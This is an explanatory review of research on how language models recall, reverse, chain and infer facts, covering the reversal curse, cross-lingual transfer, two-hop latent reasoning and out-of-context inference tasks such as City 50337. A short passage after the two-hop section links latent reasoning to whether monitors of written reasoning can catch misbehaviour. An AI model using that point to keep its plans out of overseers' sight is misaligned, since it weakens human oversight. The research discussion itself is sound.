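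Other researchers change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by next-token prediction, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80 percent on a reversal test, and Llama scored 0 percent. A new finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *DiffER* (2026) found reversal failures even in diffusion language models, which should in principle avoid them because they fill in hidden tokens across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. It traced some of the failures to long names that the models handled as separate pieces. The models also did much worse when a question about a trained fact used the inverse phrasing, such as "Whose child is A?" instead of "Who is A's parent?"

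Even after a successful remedy, a model may still store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier couldn't distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the differences between other facts. They conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, though their test can't rule out a more complicated connection.

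### Two representations of one person

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that next-token training alone can't be the whole explanation. They trained standard transformers on facts about invented people with relations such as "wife" and "husband", and gave each person and relation its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data contained many couples in both directions and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-directional facts, even though they too were trained only to predict the second person in each fact from the first. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

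When Wang and Sun replaced the vectors with two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy dropped to 0.0 percent. They see this as a failure of binding, the ability to connect different representations of the same thing. A transformer builds one representation of "Mary Stone" in its early layers when it reads her name, and another in its late layers when it is about to produce her name. If the two aren't connected, what the model learns about her as an answer isn't available when she is in the question. With one vector per person, the same vector represents her in both cases.

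Overlapping names cause a further problem. Two people who share a surname activate some of the same neurons, so an update about one disturbs what the model has stored about the other. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a person's internal representation instead of the tokens of the name. It learned reversal, but its accuracy fell as they added layers, and dropped to near zero in deeper models when 20 people shared each first name and each surname. A special memory layer that keeps each name separate recovered much of the loss. These designs require researchers to know in advance where in the network each concept appears, and the memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different thing, which isn't true of ordinary text, with its nicknames and synonyms.

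### What remains in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest from late 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the fact and asking it to continue. Then they asked about the fact in both directions, for instance where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without a chain of thought, of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. All but one of the models did worse in reverse. With a chain of thought, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

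In a multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall. A simpler explanation is that the models use only the link they learned, from the band to the club. A multiple-choice question puts "Oasis" in the context window, so the model can recall the Boardwalk from Oasis and check whether the answer fits. A model using chain of thought can do the same by naming candidate bands and checking each one.

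A gap of 9 points is small compared with the drop to zero for invented facts, probably because large corpora state many facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expected this to hide the effect for common facts but not for rare ones, which few texts state in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the effect persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most things are rarely mentioned. The controlled experiments of 2026 support this argument, since models trained only on the forward statement still scored near zero on the reverse. Tom Cruise's mother is probably no longer a useful test, because many discussions of the reversal curse now name her and her son in both orders.

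### From Arabic to English

A translated question presents a similar problem, since it asks for a fact through words that may never have appeared with it in training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a fact learned in one language helps in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted documents about them into the pretraining data of bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. They then fitted a line to the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

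accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (English documents) + β₂ × (Arabic documents)

The ratio β₂/β₁ is the value of an Arabic document relative to an English one. It was calculated in both directions and averaged. If the average were 100 percent, a document in the other language would be worth as much as one in the question's language.

A model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9 percent for English and Arabic and 1.9 percent for English and Russian. At 0.9 percent, it takes roughly 110 documents in one language to match one document in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 percent for English and Arabic. These figures are approximate because accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of documents.

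To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and a copy of English. The copy had the same words and grammar, but each token had a new number, so nothing in the input showed that token 17 and token 65,553 were the same word. The score was −2.6 percent, which is zero apart from noise, and a larger model did no better. When they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their input vector, the score rose to 82.7 percent. Without this sharing, the model had two representations of one thing and training did not connect them, as in Wang and Sun's experiments.

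Gaber and colleagues therefore tried replacing each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The score rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent, and the same method raised the Russian score to 23.3 percent. The score fell to 3.0 percent when they shuffled the dictionary, so the shared words must also have the same meaning. Most of the gap remained, which they attribute to flaws in the word mapping and to other differences between the languages.

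Models share some of what they learn between languages. Gaber and colleagues' bilingual models predicted English text slightly better than models trained on only the English half of the data. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which models developed similar internal structures for languages with no tokens in common. In their test with two copies of English, the two sets of token vectors had a similar overall arrangement, but the vectors for the same word didn't match. The model had apparently learned the same structure twice. Similar structure across languages is therefore weak evidence that facts learned in one are available in the other.

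Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow. Gaber and colleagues reply that larger models answer more questions in every language, which can look like better transfer. Their largest model is still small by current standards, so their results don't settle how much knowledge the biggest models share between languages.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether real facts transfer from English to Persian. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model then had to choose the right answer in Persian from five similar options, such as five Iranian cities, so that it couldn't guess where someone came from just because their name sounded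 Persian. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not transfer. Transfer looked much better with easier options, because the model could guess from clues like names. Facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred at all, although those that English texts mentioned frequently transferred somewhat better.

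## The singer's spouse: combining two facts learned separately

A language model can easily answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" if it may reason in writing. It writes that John Lennon performed the song, and with his name in the context window, it only has to recall his wife. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this question to show that models often fail to produce "Yoko Ono" when they must answer immediately, even if they know who performed the song and whom Lennon married.

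This is a two-hop question, meaning that its answer needs two facts chained through an item the question doesn't name. If each relation is treated as a function, the question becomes

answer = r₂(r₁(e))

Here e is the song, r₁ gives the performer of a song, and r₂ gives the spouse of a person. The unnamed item, r₁(e), is the bridge entity, in this case John Lennon.

### Two lookups in one pass

Geva and colleagues found that a model recalls a single fact by collecting attributes of the subject in its early layers and extracting the fitting one later. A two-hop question needs two lookups in a single run through the layers. At the last token of "Imagine", the lower layers have to retrieve the singer, Lennon. Higher layers then have to retrieve his wife using the representation of Lennon that the lower layers produced, since his name isn't in the text. Each layer runs only once, so a model that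 identifies Lennon at layer 20 but stores his marriage at layer 10 can't go back to look it up.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation for many failures. According to Balesni and colleagues, Biran's team found that models often identified the bridge entity correctly, but that other layers then failed to use it. The team also tried a repair called back-patching, which copies the list of numbers at some position from a later layer into an earlier one and continues the computation from there. This gives the layers in between another opportunity to use the bridge entity, and it improved the answers.

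Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged the step-by-step picture in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). They copied the numbers at one position in a layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever it is given, and checked which person or place it described. On questions that chain four facts, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name only at layer 5.6. A model that resolved each fact in turn and passed the result upwards would not show this order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related things at once, including candidates for the final answer, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them.

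The result doesn't overturn the explanation for questions like the one about the singer. Liu and colleagues found no inversion with two hops. In Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. An answer that is readable early may also be a guess. A question that ends with "head of state" could make famous presidents likely answers before the model has identified the country. This would fit their finding that in GPT-J, the weaker of their two models, disturbing the early layers did more damage at the end of the question than at the subject's name, while in Llama 3 the subject's name mattered much more.

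### Dallas and the shortcut to Austin

Researchers at Anthropic observed an intermediate step directly in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They built attribution graphs, which trace how the features active inside a model contribute to one another and to the output for a particular prompt. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a representation of Texas, which the prompt never mentions. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model combined "Texas" with a feature for saying a capital to arrive at Austin.

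A graph could misrepresent the computation, so the researchers also changed internal representations and checked whether the output changed accordingly. In a different example, where the prompt asked for the opposite of "small", they replaced the representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large". They could also manipulate the Texas step.

Balesni and colleagues note that the Anthropic study found "shortcut" circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside genuine two-hop circuits. A shortcut is any way of reaching the answer without going through the bridge entity. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model can link them without involving Texas. The question about "Imagine" has the same weakness, because many pages about the song also mention Yoko Ono. Guessing is another kind of shortcut. If the answer to most questions of some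 type is "United States", a model can do well by always giving that answer.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to exclude both kinds. They dropped questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could answer by guessing or from only part of the wording. One of the remaining questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models combined about 80 percent of the pairs of facts they knew. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they combined about 5 percent. Evans's question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize also goes through a year, so it is the hard type.

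The exclusions still depend on what outsiders can find out about the developer's private corpus. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about these facts, with each question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with written reasoning, so the models could practice the task. For the other 243 chains, the training contained only the single facts, in separate documents. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

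The models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right city, which was about the same as that of a random city from the test.

Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers can't explain a failure this complete. If facts ended up at random depths, the fact about Russ would be below the fact about Hay about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues tested this by forcing the right order, training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the facts about spouses and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about birthplaces. Direct answers stayed close to chance. The researchers also added a training objective that pushed the numbers in layer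 10 to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Three changes to the setup did produce correct answers without written reasoning:

- **Both facts in one training document.** Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions when every document that stated Russ's marriage went on to state Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues suspect that Russ's name then becomes a direct clue to Showing, which would make this a shortcut learned in training.
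- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model also had some success when it found the facts in the context window, mixed with ten other chains in random order. It didn't have to recall anything, since attention could reach both sentences.
- **One invented fact and one real fact.** The researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Over 17 small datasets of this kind, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and answered about 65 percent of questions about the real ones. It got about 20 percent of the two-hop questions right.

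The last result is the study's best evidence that a model can combine two separately learned facts inside a forward pass. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen appears in no other text, so the model can't have learned a link from her to the creator of Scala.

The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), did not include that experiment. The researchers already reported success with facts in one document or in the prompt, but they suggested that combining separately learned facts might be a fundamental limitation of language models, like the reversal curse. They also tested nine models on real facts. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, scored 0 percent on around half of the question categories when it had to answer directly. In the version revised in September 2025, they still reported the failure on invented pairs, but they dropped "curse" from the title and concluded that models are "undeniably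 capable" of two-hop reasoning. They used the scores on real facts mainly to motivate the controlled experiments, and added that the gap between direct answers and answers with written reasoning may be shrinking as models grow.

The revision also matters for monitoring models. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, any complicated plan would have to appear in their written reasoning, where people could check it. Balesni and colleagues now recommend testing directly whether such monitoring catches misbehavior, instead of inferring this from two-hop questions.

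### One hundred thousand people with friends and enemies

The failure on invented pairs might be specific to finetuning. Karmim, Martí and colleagues studied pretraining in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), using an extended version of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. They generated 100,000 people and gave each one a friend and an enemy from the same collection. Each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, because earlier work had shown that this variation makes single facts recallable.

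They then split the people into two halves of 50,000, keeping friends and enemies in the same half. The pretraining data contained biographies of everyone, plus sentences that combined two facts about people in the exposed half. No one in the held-out half appeared in a combined statement, even as someone's friend. After pretraining, the researchers finetuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out half.

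The combined sentences came in several formats. One left out the friend's name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Another included it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." Each could also appear as a structured record, with labeled slots for the person, the relation and the value. Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures. The table shows four of them and the baseline.

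| Combined facts in pretraining, for exposed people only | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Two-hop questions, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Records that leave out the friend | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the friend | 76% | 1% | 82% |

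In the baseline, the model correctly answered 97 percent of the single-fact questions about held-out people and 1 percent of the two-hop questions about them. No mixture raised the two-hop score above 2 percent. The result was the same when Karmim and colleagues counted only cases where the model had answered both single questions correctly. A second model, built like Llama 3, scored 78 percent for exposed people and 1 to 2 percent for held-out people. Scores on questions that chained three facts stayed at 1 or 2 percent for both groups.

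The sentences that name the friend were useless on their own, probably for the same reason that a single fixed biography is. Once the text has mentioned Delia Crane, the model can predict Ashford from her name, so it doesn't have to learn to link Ashford to Marcus Halloway.

The high scores for exposed people are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already states the answer to the two-hop question, so a model can store it as one more fact about Marcus. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations with particular people, not a reusable skill of combining facts. The experiment more firmly establishes the failure for the held-out half.

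It is less certain how far this failure extends to ordinary models. The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, and the researchers trained larger models, up to 774 million parameters, only on data without the combined text. They argue that size wouldn't help, because adding parameters can't supply the missing training signal. But all the text was synthetic and covered only two relations between people. It also kept the two halves strictly separate, whereas in a web corpus anyone well known appears in many kinds of sentence. The researchers leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could have the same effect as the combined sentences.

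### Facts that have never come second

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain why a model can know a fact and still be unable to use it as the second step. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts about abstract items and 273,600 two-hop facts, all built from 95 percent of the single facts. The model learned the remaining 5 percent, the reserved facts, only as single facts.

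After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions built from the ordinary facts. Later, it also improved on questions that began with a reserved fact and ended with an ordinary one. When the reserved fact came second, accuracy stayed near chance.

The difference is in what the upper layers have to do. When the model trains on the single fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono, the lower layers retrieve Ono from the words "Lennon" and "spouse", and the upper layers only convert that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Lennon, and the upper layers have to look up his spouse. If the fact about his marriage has never been the second step in training, nothing in training would have taught the upper layers to retrieve it.

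Zhang and colleagues supported this account by fitting a linear formula to the upper layers. The formula reproduced the layers' computation almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They then trained the upper layers to start from internal representations of the reserved facts instead of from words, and the model became much better at using those facts in the second step of a two-hop question.

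*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, reached a compatible conclusion by measuring how much information models of different sizes can store. It found evidence that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write out the steps. Writing out a step puts "John Lennon" back into the input, so the lower layers can retrieve what they already store about him.

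If the problem is that lower and upper layers store facts separately, a model that uses the same layers for both lookups should do better. Zhang and colleagues built one by running the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when only the second fact was reserved and to 84 percent when both were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

Another remedy changes the training data instead of the model's design. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. This encourages the model to represent Lennon the same way whether he is an answer or a subject, and it made two-hop answers reliable in synthetic tests. Wang and Sun traced the reversal curse to the same problem, in which the model represents one person differently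 in these two roles.

These findings also suggest why Balesni and colleagues had some success with Scala. The invented fact about Nadia came first, and the second fact was real. Pretraining texts may well have combined that second fact with others many times, in phrases such as "the creator of the language". In the fully invented chains, Hay's birthplace had never been the second fact in any combination. If this explanation is right, models should fail when the real fact comes first and the invented one second, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

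### A word to say and a thing to look up

Even when the second fact was real, the finetuned models correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes much of this gap to finetuning. Suppose a researcher teaches a model that a person has become a citizen of Japan, then asks who is the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary finetuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered 30 percent of such questions, compared with 51 to 54 percent of the same questions about facts they had learned in pretraining. Many of the wrong answers were "Japan".

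Shi compared the model's internal representation at the phrase for the person's country with the one it computes when it reads about Japan. Finetuning had taught the model to say "Japan", but it had not brought the two representations any closer together in the layers that the second lookup uses. The representation there still resembled the old country's. When Shi replaced it with the one the original model computes for "Japan", accuracy in one of the models rose from 21–28 percent, depending on the finetuning method, to about 55 percent. So the model could perform the second lookup when it had the right input.

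Shi's remedy adds a term to the training error:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the list of numbers the model computes in a chosen layer at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is what the original model computes in the same layer for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". The term is zero when the two lists match. Another term keeps the representations of other people's countries from changing. With this training, the three models answered 62 to 71 percent of the questions correctly, more than with their original facts. On Balesni and colleagues' mixture of invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B improved from 17 to 49 percent. It scored 67 percent when the question named the real item directly, so most of the gap had closed.

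In all these tests, the bridge entity was something the model had already learned about, such as Japan. The method therefore doesn't show how to make a model combine two new facts.

### Larger models

In the controlled experiments, models seem barely able to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. A November 2026 result in Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* points the same way. The prompt contains three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would score 33.3 percent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, and most of this advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

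The strongest models of 2025 did much better, even with facts they had to recall. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions whose bridge entity is usually a number, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the question is about 1937. Few texts would connect the element with that year's laureate, and Greenblatt chose question types for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

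| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after the question. The counting adds no information but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17 percent on two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent. The extra positions can't make up for finishing the first lookup in too late a layer to do the second, because a standard transformer passes information between positions only from lower layers to higher ones. They probably help by letting the model do more lookups in parallel.

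Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started its answers for it and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Opus 4's 31 percent is therefore the safer figure, and it is still far above guessing. Both models did much better on questions that go through numbers than the 5 percent on years in SOCRATES would suggest, although the two tests use different questions and prompts.

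The evidence includes near-total failure in small models and moderate success in large ones. One likely reason for the difference is that web text often combines well-known facts, in phrases like "the singer's widow" or "that year's laureate". Zhang and colleagues found that a model can use a fact as the second step if the fact has appeared in that position in training, which was never the case for the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' experiments. Capacity probably matters too. If a model has to learn a fact twice to use it in both positions, a large model has more room for the second copy and more layers in which to put it. The experiments with invented facts may also understate what models can do with knowledge from pretraining, since finetuning stores facts in a form that is harder to build on.

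The practice explanation predicts that models should do better with more familiar facts. Greenblatt's data only partly support this. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53 percent.

All the models Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why longer chains are so much harder. They trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts, and found that the models could learn to answer directly. But as the chains got longer, the number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the length, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

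## City 50337: inferring what no single document says

In the two-hop experiments, the training data stated every fact the model needed, and the model only had to chain them. But a corpus also implies things that nobody wrote down. A company's delivery times to a few hundred towns can reveal the location of its warehouse even if no page has the address. A model has to infer, rather than recall, a latent fact like this, which many documents jointly imply and none states.

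In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models infer facts that no single training document states. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on short statements that each gave the distance or compass direction between a code-named place and another city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney or that it is north of Kinshasa. No statement named the place or its country. When the researchers asked which city the code name stood for, the models often correctly answered "Paris".

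In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model infers a latent fact from evidence spread over many training documents and uses it to answer other kinds of questions, with none of the evidence in the context window. For City 50337, the inference probably happens during training rather than in the forward pass.

### Why one distance is not enough

The researchers produced the figure for Sydney by calculating its true distance from Paris, adding a random error of up to 200 km in either direction and rounding to the nearest 100 km. The error kept the model from matching a distance it had memorized.

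On its own, the statement fits every place on a circle with a radius of about 3,100 km, centered on the point opposite Sydney, in the Atlantic southwest of the Azores. Paris lies on this circle, but so do London, Edinburgh, Halifax in Canada and Bamako in Mali, within the margin of error.

In another training statement, City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago, Chile. That excludes Halifax and Bamako, which are both less than 9,000 km from Santiago. Paris, London and Edinburgh remain, because the rings around Sydney and Santiago run nearly parallel through western Europe. The distance to a city in a different direction separates them better. Cairo, for instance, is about 3,200 km from Paris, 3,500 km from London and 3,900 km from Edinburgh.

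With errors of up to 200 km, a single statement about Cairo could still leave both Paris and London possible. Many statements together settle the matter, because their errors largely cancel. An error spread evenly between −200 and +200 km has a standard deviation of 400/√12, or about 115 km. The average of n independent errors of this size has a standard deviation of

115 / √n km

For 100 statements this is less than 12 km, and the training data compared each code-named place with 500 known cities.

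The model has already learned from pretraining roughly how far Paris is from Sydney, Santiago and Cairo. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves its predictions for all the distance statements at once, so each training step can push the weights a little further in that direction. This can happen without the model explicitly working out the city's location through geometry.

### Naming the city and its food

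Treutlein and colleagues used five hidden cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and trained ten GPT-3.5 models with different code names. Each model trained once on each of about 5,000 statements per hidden city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't just pick a neighbor of the nearest city mentioned.

The models' distance estimates for distant cities that were not in the training data were off by 283 km on average. When asked to name the hidden city, they were right 56 percent of the time. They also had to choose a common local food from five options, with wrong answers from nearby countries. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. On average, the models gave the right food a probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for blind guessing.

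The food question needs a second lookup to identify the country the city is in. Balesni and colleagues found that a finetuned model could chain an invented fact to a real one in only about 20 percent of cases. The tests aren't directly comparable, but Shi's analysis suggests one reason why City 50337 might be easier. Ordinary finetuning on "her country is Japan" trains a model to output "Japan" without giving it a representation that later layers can use. A model that predicts distances has to use its stored information about Paris rather than output the name, which is closer to what the food question requires.

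The setup helped the models in two ways. An instruction used in both training and testing described the model as working for a GPS company that gives cities code numbers, so the model knew that City 50337 was a real city and only had to work out which one. The hidden cities were also all famous, because the method had failed on less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Its answers reflected both the distances and a strong tendency to name well-known places.

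### Coins, functions and sums

The city task relies on geography the model already knows. Treutlein and colleagues also tested other kinds of latent facts, starting with the bias of a coin. Each training example gave the result of a single flip of one of four coins, which had names such as KLS. Two coins were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails. Depending on the model, the biased coins landed on their favored side 70 or 80 percent of the time.

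A single flip provides almost no evidence about whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.7 or 0.8. Even with the best possible cutoff for the number of heads, it takes at least 122 flips to identify the right probability 90 percent of the time. Over 122 flips, you would expect about 85 heads if the probability is 0.7 and 98 if it is 0.8. The models had 1,500 training examples per coin.

When asked whether a biased coin had a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, all the models preferred 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. GPT-3.5 could often say which side a coin favored, but not whether a coin was biased at all. The models also learned the bias too strongly, giving heads a probability of over 90 percent after training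 on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time. The researchers don't know why, but suspect either earlier training on human preferences or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's finetuning service.

In the function task, each training example was a few lines of Python code that called a function with a meaningless six-letter name, followed by the output. The 19 functions were simple, such as x + 14, 3x, or x divided by 3 and rounded down. The training examples never included the functions' definitions. After training, GPT-3.5 could still write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, find an input that would produce a given output, and pick the right description in words. It did worse on functions that combined multiplication and addition.

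Finding the input from the output looks like an exception to the reversal curse, since the training examples always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a function is easier to reverse than an arbitrary link between two names. Once the model has learned that the function adds 14, it can undo the addition using what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining gives it no similar way to get from a film title to Daphne Barrington.

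Results varied widely between similar functions. The models correctly defined x − 1 about 65 percent of the time but almost never x + 5, which they often gave as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. In another run they did well on functions with much larger constants, such as x + 883, so the size of the number can't explain the difference. Some errors came from the made-up names, since a name that began with "py" could lead the model to answer with a technical description of a Python object.

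The last of these tasks used eight names, each standing for 0 or 1. Each training example listed several of the names and whether their sum was odd or even. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, four of the eight possible combinations remain, so the model needs several such sums to find any value. After training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is slightly weaker evidence of combining documents than it seems, because names could repeat within a sum. Since A + A is always even, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. About 18 percent of the sums with five names reduce to a single name in this way, and each of these reveals a value by itself.

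### A rule with no name

In all these tasks, the latent fact is about something with a name, such as "City 50337" or "KLS". The model could attach what it learned to the name and infer from it that there was something to learn about. Treutlein and colleagues therefore designed a task without names. For each model, they picked two of five functions, for example x − 1 and 3x. Each training example used one of the two, chosen at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. The examples did not name the functions or mention that there were two.

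GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When it had to pick the functions from a list of five, with credit only for choosing exactly the right two, it scored poorly but better than the baseline. It also did better than chance at identifying how many functions there were and the largest or smallest possible output for a given input.

The test questions still contained a strong cue. Each began with a prompt in the same format as the training examples, with the outputs blanked out, because this improved the results. So the model may have linked the two functions to the format instead of to a name.

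### The same data in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than the finetuned models on every task, and no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and sums. Using 200 examples instead of 10 made little or no difference. On the city questions, the stronger GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when both had examples in the prompt, but still worse than finetuned models.

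The reversal curse showed the opposite pattern, because attention could retrieve Daphne Barrington's name from a sentence in the prompt. No sentence about City 50337 contains the word "Paris", so a model given the distances in its prompt would have to combine many of them in a single forward pass. Finetuning spreads the same work over hundreds of training steps.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the models probably learn the latent facts during finetuning, rather than memorizing the distances and working out the city only when asked. If GPT-3.5 can't work out the city with the distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so while also having to recall them. However, the researchers did not try to get the best possible results from prompts, and a model that could write out its reasoning might have solved some of these tasks easily.

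GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers finetuned both models (they left out the functions because of the cost). On the city task, GPT-4 was also better at the training task, with an average error of about 180 km compared with 280 km. On the coins, the sums and the unnamed functions, the two models were equally good at predicting new examples like those in training, but GPT-4 was better at answering questions about the latent fact. This suggests that larger models are better at this kind of inference and don't merely fit the data more closely. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ, and both are now several generations old.

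### Stories cut into sentences

An earlier experiment seemed to show that models can't combine information from separate documents. *EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,800 generated short stories, such as one in which Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday. The researchers finetuned one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories split into single sentences, with titles like "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". They then asked both copies questions such as how many times Tom went fishing. The models had to write out the whole story before answering.

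The models were T5, Flan-T5 and OPT, in sizes up to about 3 billion parameters. Copies trained on whole stories did much better than copies trained on separate sentences, which mostly failed at recall and often wrote sentences that were not in the story. When the copies trained on separate sentences did recall a story correctly, they reasoned about it at least as well as the others. Larger models did better with both kinds of training. From this trend, Prato and colleagues estimated that a model trained on separate sentences would need 172 billion parameters to match one with 80 million trained on whole stories. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

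They blamed the training objective. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't push it to connect two texts unless one helps predict the other. Knowing that Tom went fishing on Monday doesn't help predict what he did on Wednesday, because a program chose his activities at random.

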